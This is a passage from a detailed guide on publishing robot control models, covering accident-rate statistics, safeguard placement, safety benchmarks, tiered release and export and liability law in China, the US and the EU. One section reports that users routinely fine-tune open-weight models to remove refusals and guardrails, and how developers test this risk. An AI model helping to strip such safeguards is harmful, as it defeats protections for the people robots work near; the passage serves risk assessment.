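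A short partner phase can't rule out rare accidents. If a robot runs for *n* hours without one, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/*n* per hour. This is because the chance of *n* hours without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of an accident in any one hour, and this falls to 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*. Suppose three partners each run a robot for 40 hours a week for eight weeks, or 960 hours in total, and report no serious accident. The true rate could still be as high as one every 320 hours. Their record is even weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because the developer chose partners it trusted.

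### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Some safeguards are part of the weights, while others are in separate software, the robot or the workplace. Releasing the weights for open download affects each kind differently.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After an open download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | In the weights | Users can train the model on what the developer removed |
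| Refusals | In the weights | Users can remove them by fine-tuning |
| Monitoring and blocking of requests | On the developer's server | Lost |
| A second model that checks plans | In separate software | Works only if the user installs it |
| Speed and force limits | In the robot's controller | Remain unless the robot's owner changes them |
| Certified safety controller | In separate hardware | Remains, because it can stop the motors whatever the model outputs |
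| Emergency stop | In the robot or beside it | Remains, but somebody has to be there to press it |
| Fences, training and site rules | In the workplace | Remain where an employer enforces them, but few homes have any |

Users quickly remove safeguards from language models with published weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models whose makers deliberately removed the guardrails. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI had expected this, so before the release it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, tested the result, and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. A robot developer can copy this method by fine-tuning its own policy on a harmless stand-in for the worst plausible use.

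Researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, covers training that resists later tampering, encryption of the weights, and "unlearning", which erases selected knowledge from a trained model. The report describes all three as being at an early stage. Unlearning suits robots less well than chatbots. A developer might erase a chatbot's instructions for making a toxin, but a robot policy uses the same movement to pass hot tea to an adult or to a toddler, so erasing the dangerous action would also erase the useful one.

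The same difficulty limits data filtering. According to *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the smaller VLA, Google filtered the training data for safety and quality. The card also notes that a model restricted to physical actions can't produce harmful text. For physical harm, the card recommends three further layers: a reasoning model that judges whether a task is sensible, low-level controllers that handle collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. All three are outside the VLA, so Google relies on external safeguards even for a model whose weights it keeps private.

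A model that stops for people is useful, but it doesn't replace a certified safety controller. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes an earlier version of the model, warns that a similar feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Engineers have to show how rarely a safety-rated system can fail dangerously, which is very hard to do for a neural network that interprets camera images.

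Google compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The comparison works only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss 10% of hazards would together miss 1% if their failures were independent. But if both rely on the same camera, and 5% of hazards are outside its view, together they will miss at least 5%. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends an independent monitor that can restrict or stop commands as they reach the robot, in addition to safety training and checks on planned actions.

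### Testing whether a model recognises danger

Google's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark tests how well AI models understand physical danger (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*). It is based on injury reports from US emergency departments and on robot limits inspired by industrial safety standards. The researchers used AI to turn this material into scenarios, images and short videos, and people supplied the correct answers.

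| Part | What the model has to do | Results in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 319 scenarios | Name the likely injury, then judge the effect of an action | Three leading models averaged 92.3% at naming the injury, but the top score for judging an action was 74% |
| Video, 287 clips | Recognise the danger and find the last moment to intervene | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips |
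| Images, 164 scenes | Point to objects a robot can handle within its stated limits | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of scenes |

In one image test, the robot can lift up to 10 kg with one arm, needs both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kg, and can't lift anything heavier. The model has to point to objects that meet those limits. With 164 scenes, the 95% interval around the best result is about 31% to 46%, so even the best model broke the limits often. The measure counts a violation only when the model points to a forbidden object, so a model that pointed to nothing would get a perfect score.

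The timing errors are large for a moving robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last safe moment was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and an arm moving at half a metre a second travels almost 40 cm in that time. Smaller models, which are the most likely to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones. More computation before answering improved the results, as did training the models to reason about a robot's limits.

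Hansen and Xu reported in July 2026 that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other companies' leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Requests for help need careful scoring, because a robot that asks every minute would be safe but useless. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* recommends weighing the benefit of asking against the response time and the burden on people. On 10 November, Parada (2026) announced a newer VLA, advertised as safer, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, so the July results don't describe Google's latest model.

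Google designed these tests and has an interest in the outcome, but it has published ASIMOV-2.0, so others can repeat that part.

The benchmark has a more basic limitation for anyone releasing a VLA, because it scores answers and pointing rather than movement. A policy that outputs only joint positions can't take the test. Developers also can't assume that such a policy would obey a written warning, since Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 usually went for the familiar object even when the instruction named another. Google's card for the On-Device model lists more relevant measures, including collision rates and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but gives no figures for them. A developer publishing a VLA should report the number of collisions and the highest contact force on a named robot.

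### Licence restrictions

A licence can forbid weapons, surveillance or use near people, but to enforce those terms the developer has to find out about a violation, identify the user and act against them through a court or a contract. *Beyond the Binary* describes how Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's Llama models for a military project even though the licence prohibited military use. It concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public.

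This is only one case, and it concerns a language model. Enforcement would probably be harder for a robot policy, which can run offline in a private building and leave no text or images for anyone to find. Restrictions still influence companies that have lawyers, insurers and customers. But careful users may avoid a useful model because they can't tell whether a phrase such as "safety-critical" covers their work. A developer that needs a restriction to hold should host the model or sign contracts with named users, so that it can at least cut off access or withhold updates.

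### Tiered release and its critics

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Most models would remain open. A model that crossed a risk threshold but was valuable for research would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank checks people who apply for medical data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments without copying the weights. Some future models might not fit any of these tiers, and their developers wouldn't release them.

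Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in each field. The proposal responds to inconsistency in the evaluations developers publish. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without publishing comparable evaluations.

The main objection to tiers is that they could entrench large developers. Much of the cost of a safety assessment doesn't depend on the size of the project. A $200,000 assessment would add 1% to the cost of a $20 million project and triple the cost of a $100,000 one. Verified access also favours people with a recognised employer over hobbyists, new companies and researchers in countries the verifier knows little about. NTIA notes that monitoring obligations can be especially costly for smaller companies, and that open models give small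 businesses access to resources they might otherwise lack.

*Beyond the Binary* accepts that these systems need continuing investment and says that developers committed to openness should be prepared to pay for them. Google can afford that more easily than a university group can. Publicly funding the tests, or setting the threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research policies, would better answer the objection that tiers entrench large developers. Whether they do therefore depends mostly on where the thresholds are and who pays for the tests.

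Setting a threshold for physical capability is difficult. Parameter counts don't work, because a small controller can move a heavy robot. Benchmark scores depend on the robot body, the cameras and the amount of fine-tuning. In Google's card for On-Device 2, for example, the model's success rate on the low-cost SO-101 arm rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the hours of fine-tuning data per task increased. If a rule restricted models that succeed more than half the time, whether it covered the same weights would depend on how much fine-tuning data was used before the test.

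A usable threshold would have to specify the robot, the task, the environment and the amount of fine-tuning allowed. For example, it might apply to any model that, after at most one day of fine-tuning, lets a robot costing under $20,000 reach an unfamiliar outdoor destination without an operator in at least 80% of trials. Someone would need to update the threshold as robots became cheaper, and developers might tune their models to score just under 80%.

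### A worked decision

In this invented example, a university laboratory has finished two models. One is a VLA that sorts test tubes with a small arm bolted to a table. The other is a controller that keeps a 50 kg four-legged robot upright as it moves outdoors at up to 3 metres a second.

The arm policy succeeds in 172 of 200 trials, which puts its true success rate at roughly 80% to 90%. The best public policy, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, succeeds in 165, a difference that could be due to chance. In 27 of the arm policy's 28 failures, the arm drops a tube or stops short. In the remaining failure, it presses on the rack until the force limit stops it. The laboratory also tests the arm on a mobile base in unfamiliar rooms, where it succeeds in 2 of 30 trials. The policy would therefore add very little to what a harmful user can already do.

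The evidence about the walking controller is less reassuring. On a 200-metre woodland path, the robot finishes 46 of 50 runs without falling, compared with 30 for the best public controller and 27 for the manufacturer's own. After a day of further training, the new controller also works on a much cheaper robot, which finishes 35 runs instead of 12. When the laboratory adds public navigation software, the original robot reaches 17 of 20 destinations without an operator. The controller gives cheap machines an ability they lacked, and someone could use such a machine to carry a dangerous load.

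Accidents matter too, because the 50 kg robot has 225 joules of kinetic energy at 3 metres a second, compared with 25 joules at 1 metre a second. Users could remove a speed limit from the laboratory's own code, so the laboratory asks the manufacturer to set one in the robot's firmware.

| | Tabletop arm policy | Outdoor walking controller |
|---|---|---|
| Parts released to everyone | Weights, manifest, all code, trial records, and demonstrations without faces | Paper, test course, trial records and videos of falls |
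| Parts released to approved users | None needed | Weights and training code |
| Access | Open download | Gated download for six months, then a review |
| Conditions | The base model's licence, and Apache 2.0 for the code | Named robot and site, no onward sharing, firmware speed limit near people |
| What would change the choice | A new version succeeds in most trials on a mobile base in unfamiliar rooms | A public controller does about as well on the same course, which would justify open download |

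The laboratory restricts the controller's training code because anyone who had it could reproduce the weights overnight. The original training run, done in simulation, took nine hours on one graphics card. Withholding only the weights would inconvenience honest users and barely slow people who intend misuse. The arm policy is different because its behaviour depends on demonstrations as well as code.

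Some members of the laboratory want to publish the controller immediately. They argue that rescue teams could use it, so the laboratory opens applications to rescue organisations as well as universities. They also argue that the robot still needs someone to choose its destination. The laboratory rejects this argument because public software can already guide the robot to a destination. Finally, they argue that another group will probably publish something similar within a year, so the laboratory decides to review the restriction after six months instead of keeping it indefinitely. The restriction will stay if a new test then shows that the controller can also enable cheap robots to carry heavy loads reliably.

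### After the release

The laboratory gives every release a version number and a hash, and never replaces a file under an old number. Each new version comes with a list of changes and its results on the same short set of trials. Older versions stay available so that others can repeat published results, unless the laboratory finds a dangerous fault in one.

Users send fault reports to a shared address that doesn't depend on one student. The form has fields for the version, robot, gripper, action statistics, controller settings and a video. One person checks new reports every working day and can immediately post a warning to stop using a version. The laboratory publishes confirmed faults even when it has no fix, and announces the date when it will stop answering reports.

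Suppose that in the fifth week a user reports that the arm moves about 40% too far. The hashes show that the checkpoint is correct but the laboratory uploaded action statistics from an earlier experiment. The laboratory posts a warning the same day, corrects the file, reruns the saved inputs and 20 trials, and publishes a new version. Users who downloaded the policy anonymously will see the warning only if they return to the page or have joined the mailing list. The laboratory can write directly to everyone approved for the walking controller, which is one of the few ways gated access still helps after the download.

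When the laboratory withdraws a file, it removes the download but keeps the page, with the version number, hash, date, reason and recommended replacement. It asks sites that host copies to do the same. Its loading software also blocks any checkpoint on a list of withdrawn versions, although a user can remove this block and an offline robot may have an old list. The laboratory keeps a private copy of each withdrawn file because someone investigating an accident may need to run the version the robot was using.

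## Checking the law before publishing

A developer can decide who gets a model, but not which export, import and liability rules apply to it. A single release may have Chinese, American and European authors and be used on robots from all three places. None of these places has a rule written for robot checkpoints, so the developer has to work out which existing legal category each file belongs to. This section describes the rules as of 5 December 2026.

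### China's licences for legged robots

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and General Administration of Customs issued Announcement No. 63. From 29 December, exporters need a licence for certain legged robots and for related joints, software and technology. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson citing reconnaissance and bomb disposal as military uses. In the ministry's full statement, the spokesperson promised to approve applications that comply with the rules.

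| Entry | What it covers | Which robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robots (2B905.a) | Complete machines that reach any one of seven thresholds | Legged and wheel-legged robots, but not one- or two-legged machines unless they can join into a controlled one |
| Joints (2B905.b) | Joints above 200 newton-metres and 100 newton-metres per kilogram | Robots covered by the first entry |
| Software (2D905) | Operating systems, simulation systems, platforms linking robots to the cloud, and systems for data collection and model training | All legged robots |
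| Technology (2E905) | Ten kinds, including motion and task control, decision-making, navigation, dexterous hands and multi-robot coordination | All legged robots |

The thresholds for a four-legged robot include a top speed of 20 km/h, a range of 15 km and the ability to climb a 30 cm step. The robot in the previous section's example moves at only 10.8 km/h, but it would still be subject to legal controls if it could climb a 30 cm step.

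The announcement defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that moves on one or more legs, so software specially designed for humanoids is on the list. Stan (2026), in *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December*, reads the text the same way. Gao Junyao, a robotics researcher at Beijing Institute of Technology, told China National Radio (2026) that the controls don't include humanoids, but he based this on a note that excludes one- and two-legged machines only from the first entry. Huxiu advised on 4 December that companies check a humanoid and its software separately.

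The exception for basic research is also narrow. It covers motion and task control technology, but not navigation, decision-making or anything in the software entry. A university group could rely on the exception for a description of its walking method, but not for the simulator and training system it built to develop that method. The announcement doesn't define basic research, so it is unclear whether a controller qualifies if a company paid for part of the work.

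The software and technology entries apply only to items specially designed for legged robots, so they do not cover a policy for an arm bolted to a table. It is harder to tell whether a VLA trained on arms, wheeled robots and humanoids together counts as "specially designed" for legged robots, and the announcement gives no test for such cases.

### Whether weights are covered and uploading is an export

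The announcement does not mention model weights. A walking controller's weights arguably contain motion control technology in a form anyone can run, which would put them in the technology entry. But the ministry listed systems for training models and left out the models themselves. Its answers to reporters don't address the question.

It is also unclear whether putting a file online counts as exporting it. Article 2 of China's Export Control Law covers moving a controlled item out of the country, and a Chinese person or organisation providing one to a foreigner. Emailing controlled training code to a colleague in Boston would clearly count. A public upload has no particular recipient, but a developer who puts a file where foreigners can download it is arguably providing it to them.

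Huxiu notes that the licensing procedure requires companies to check the final user and the intended use, which nobody can do for anonymous downloads. If a public upload does count as an export, getting a licence for it may be practically impossible.

The earlier Announcement No. 62 of 2025, on rare-earth technology, expressly excluded technology already in the public domain, but No. 63 has no such clause. The ministry may have wanted to control published legged-robot technology, or it may have thought the exclusion too obvious to repeat. Even such an exclusion might not protect the first person to publish a technology, because it isn't public until then.

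Under Article 12 of the same law, an exporter can ask the authorities whether an item is controlled, and they must answer promptly. A licence takes longer. According to Huxiu, guidance that Beijing's authorities issued on 2 December gives the ministry 45 working days (about nine weeks) after it accepts an application, not counting some special reviews. Unitree, AgiBot and LimX Dynamics have been expanding abroad through open developer platforms, software licences and joint research, so they have more reason to ask the authorities than a company that sells only finished robots.

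### China's wider proposal on AI exports

Announcement No. 63 amends China's list of dual-use items. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts, with a separate licensing procedure. Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO (2025), compares the two systems in *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正*. A developer may have to check a release against both the list and the catalogue.

On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue. It would add 14 bans and 26 restrictions, and 23 of these 40 entries concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). According to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports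 of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. A robot control policy like OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, is far below the size threshold but might still be restricted for its capabilities.

The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the final version keeps this exclusion, a Chinese company could offer a restricted model to foreign customers as a hosted service more easily than it could publish the weights.

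The catalogue was still a proposal when EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) appeared on 29 October. The article reports that some technology transfers have required advance registration since 16 October. A developer with a Chinese partner should confirm this requirement with the ministry, since it could already affect a release planned for this month.

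Observers disagree about where Chinese policy is heading. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) described official meetings with technology companies about limits on closed and more open models. It also reported that Chinese legal experts, in a May discussion, had proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive models.

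In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the government supports open models but gives equal weight to control, and has not decided how to balance the two. He points out that officials could have stopped recent releases such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 but didn't. After the October draft, Catherine Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was showing it could stop the flow of models but was not yet doing so. The software entry for legged robots is further along than any of these ideas because it has a legal text and a starting date.

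### How US export rules treat published models

The US Export Administration Regulations take almost the opposite approach. Under section 734.7, technology or software is published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a public website. The regulations do not cover published items, apart from a few exceptions such as some encryption software, so an ordinary open download of robot weights needs no export licence. Separate rules cover technology designed for weapons, and sanctions law may still forbid helping particular people.

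A gated release can fail the condition about further dissemination. In the previous section's example, approved users of the walking controller promised not to pass it on, so it would not count as published. The laboratory would have to classify the controller and check each foreign recipient. It might not need a licence for most of them, but the safety restriction creates legal work that an open download avoids.

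Sharing material before publication can also count as an export, even inside the United States. If an American laboratory gives unpublished source code to a foreign national, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country. University teams usually rely on the exception for fundamental research, which covers results that the researchers intend to publish.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced a control on model weights in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Entry 4E091 covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, MolmoAct2's robot-specific training took about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, roughly 1/7,500 of the threshold.

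On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. Developers of very large private models should still check whether the entry remains in the regulations. Open releases are unaffected either way, because the entry always excluded published weights.

The US government can still restrict access to a particular model, even though the 2025 framework has ended. In June 2026, according to a July report in The Straits Times, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. The case concerned hosted language models rather than open weights.

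### What the US action on foreign robots covers

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses a national security risk. The FCC (2026) cites an interagency finding that foreign robots could collect data on Americans and that attackers could take control of them remotely. Equipment on the list can't receive FCC authorisation unless the Department of War grants conditional approval.

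CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) calls this an import ban, which describes the effect better than the mechanism. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them. A new model without authorisation therefore can't enter the market.

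CAICT's *United States*, a summary by a Chinese government research institute, describes the devices as mobile machines such as humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots. An arm bolted to a table appears to fall outside that definition. Coverage depends on where the robot is produced, regardless of the company's nationality. The law firm Pillsbury explains that a robot counts as foreign-produced unless it would qualify as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules. Those rules generally consider where a product's components come from as well as where it is assembled, so final assembly in the United States might not be enough.

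The action applies to new models. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* says that people can keep using robots they already own, and that retailers can keep importing and selling models the FCC has authorised. Jiang, Xiong and Ye (2026) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun write in *准入式贸易管控* that manufacturers can also make some software and firmware updates to those models until at least 1 January 2029.

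The limit on importing robots does not apply to downloading weights. The robot entry on the FCC's list names devices, although the list does include software when a determination calls for it, such as Kaspersky's antivirus software. An American laboratory can download Xiaomi's weights and run them on an arm it already owns without asking the FCC. It is less clear how far a foreign manufacturer can go in delivering a new control policy as an update to an authorised robot. A bug fix fits the purpose of the exception better than an update that gives the robot new abilities.

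### Four European laws

In the European Union, a developer's duties depend largely on whether it supplies a product commercially. A university that gives away weights may have few duties, while a company that builds the same weights into a machine has many.

| Law | When it applies | Free and open-source releases |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | In stages; 2 August 2027 for AI in machinery under the 2024 text, but later under a provisional deal | Excludes open-source AI systems, except for high-risk and prohibited uses and uses with transparency duties |
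| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | No exemption |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Excludes software supplied outside a commercial activity; lighter duties for some supporting organisations |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Excludes software supplied outside a commercial activity |

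The AI Act's date is the least certain. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for AI in products until as late as 2 August 2028. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to that date and to regulating AI in machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation. A developer should check both points in the current consolidated text, because summaries written before the deal may be wrong.

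Under the 2024 text, AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an assessment by an independent body. The Machinery Regulation requires that assessment when machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A network that determines when the robot must stop for a person could be high-risk, but a policy that moves test tubes while a separate certified controller handles emergency stops normally would not be. It is unsettled whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

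The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use two indicators to identify them: training with more than 10²³ calculations, and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A VLA that outputs only joint positions lacks that ability, but a world action model that generates video from instructions might have it. Its developer could avoid some documentation duties by releasing it under a free and open-source licence, but would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

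The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A company that sells a robot has to check the components it uses, including free ones, and handle vulnerabilities during the support period. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours. Foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use have lighter duties and face no administrative fines under the Act.

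The Act defines software as computer code, which describes inference code better than a file of numbers. It is unclear whether weights published alone count as software, but this matters little once someone builds them into a robot, because the robot itself is a product with digital elements. The Act's definition of open-source software requires a licence that lets everyone freely use, modify and redistribute it. Google's restrictions on Gemma may therefore put a derivative such as π0.5 outside the exemption, even if the code has an Apache licence.

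### Who is responsible for a downloaded policy

If a European company downloads a free policy, installs it in a robot arm and sells the arm, the company is the manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. It must assess the risks, prepare the technical file and attach the CE mark, which declares that the machine meets EU requirements. It can't pass these duties to the university that published the weights.

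A factory that installs the policy in an arm it already owns may also become a manufacturer if the change is a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the original manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Replacing a fixed movement behind a fence with a learned one of the same speed and reach might not qualify, but removing the fence because the new policy is meant to avoid people would be much more likely to.

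If the arm injures someone, the new Product Liability Directive lets them claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but they must show a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive treats software as a product. Under its recitals, a company that builds free, non-commercial software into its product is liable for defects in that software, while the people who wrote it are not. An Apache licence disclaims liability towards the company that accepted it, but can't remove an injured bystander's rights.

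A company that publishes weights has less legal certainty than a university. If it supplies them as part of its business, it may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. Charging for the weights would make this likely. It is unclear whether giving them away to help sell processors, hosting or robot arms counts as supplying them commercially. National courts will have to decide, and none can yet have ruled on a product sold under the new rules.

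In these disputes, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. A manufacturer that kept the manifest, file hashes and operating record can show which policy was running, what changed and when.

American liability law varies by state, and courts have not settled whether a free model file is a product. An injured person would probably sue the companies that made, modified or operated the robot, and might also sue the model's publisher for negligence. China's Civil Code makes the producer of a defective product liable, and China's Product Quality Law defines products as things made or processed for sale. A robot sold with a checkpoint installed fits that definition, but it is unclear whether a checkpoint released for free does.

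### One controller in three legal systems

In this invented example, laboratories in Hangzhou, Pittsburgh and Genoa have developed a walking controller for a four-legged robot and a humanoid, both made in China. Hangzhou wrote the simulation and training software, Pittsburgh trained the weights, and Genoa ran the trials. They want to publish everything under Apache 2.0 on 1 February 2027. A German company plans to install the controller in inspection robots and sell them.

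| Question | Answer on 5 December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Will Hangzhou need a licence to send new versions of the training system to Pittsburgh after 29 December? | Yes, because the team designed it specially for legged robots | Settled |
| Does the research exception cover that system? | No, it covers only motion and task control technology | Settled |
| Does the humanoid version escape the software entry? | No, the entry covers all legged robots | Settled |
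| Are the weights a controlled item? | The announcement doesn't name them | Open |
| Is a public upload an export? | The announcement doesn't address it | Open |
| Will the October proposal apply? | Not unless the ministries adopt it, and the final scope may differ | Open |
| **United States** | | |
| Does Pittsburgh need an export licence to post the weights? | No, if anyone can download and share them | Settled |
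| Would a gated download have the same exemption? | No, if users can't pass the files on | Settled |
| Can a laboratory in Texas download the controller? | Yes, the FCC's robot entry covers devices | Settled |
| Can the manufacturer sell a new model of either robot there? | Only with a conditional approval | Settled |
| Can it add the controller to an authorised model as an update? | It depends on the limits of the FCC's exception | Open |
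| **European Union** | | |
| Does the free release escape the AI Act? | Yes, unless someone supplies it for a high-risk or prohibited use or one with transparency duties | Settled |
| Are the weights alone software under the Cyber Resilience Act? | The definition refers to computer code | Open |
| Who must show that the German company's robots are safe? | The company, as their manufacturer | Settled |
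| Does the controller trigger an independent assessment? | Only if it performs a safety function and counts as self-evolving | Open |
| Is Genoa liable if a robot falls on someone? | Not under the new directive, if the release is non-commercial | Settled |

The work done in Hangzhou should be the team's first concern. The private transfer to Pittsburgh has a named foreign recipient, so it is a clearer case of an export than the public release. Posting the files from Genoa wouldn't avoid the export question, because the files would first have to go from Hangzhou to Italy.

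The team asks the ministry in December whether the weights are controlled and whether a public upload needs a licence. If the ministry accepts an application on 29 December, 45 working days would end in March, after the planned release date. The laboratories therefore postpone the release and stop sending new versions of the training system out of China until they have an answer.

The Pittsburgh team keeps the download open and does not ban redistribution, so that the files count as published under US rules. The Genoa team records that nobody is paying for the release and states which robots it tested. Before the German company sells its first robot, it completes its own risk assessment and adds a certified controller that can cut power to the motors. It also has to check how the robot comes to rest, because a legged robot that loses power can fall on the person the emergency stop was meant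 to protect.
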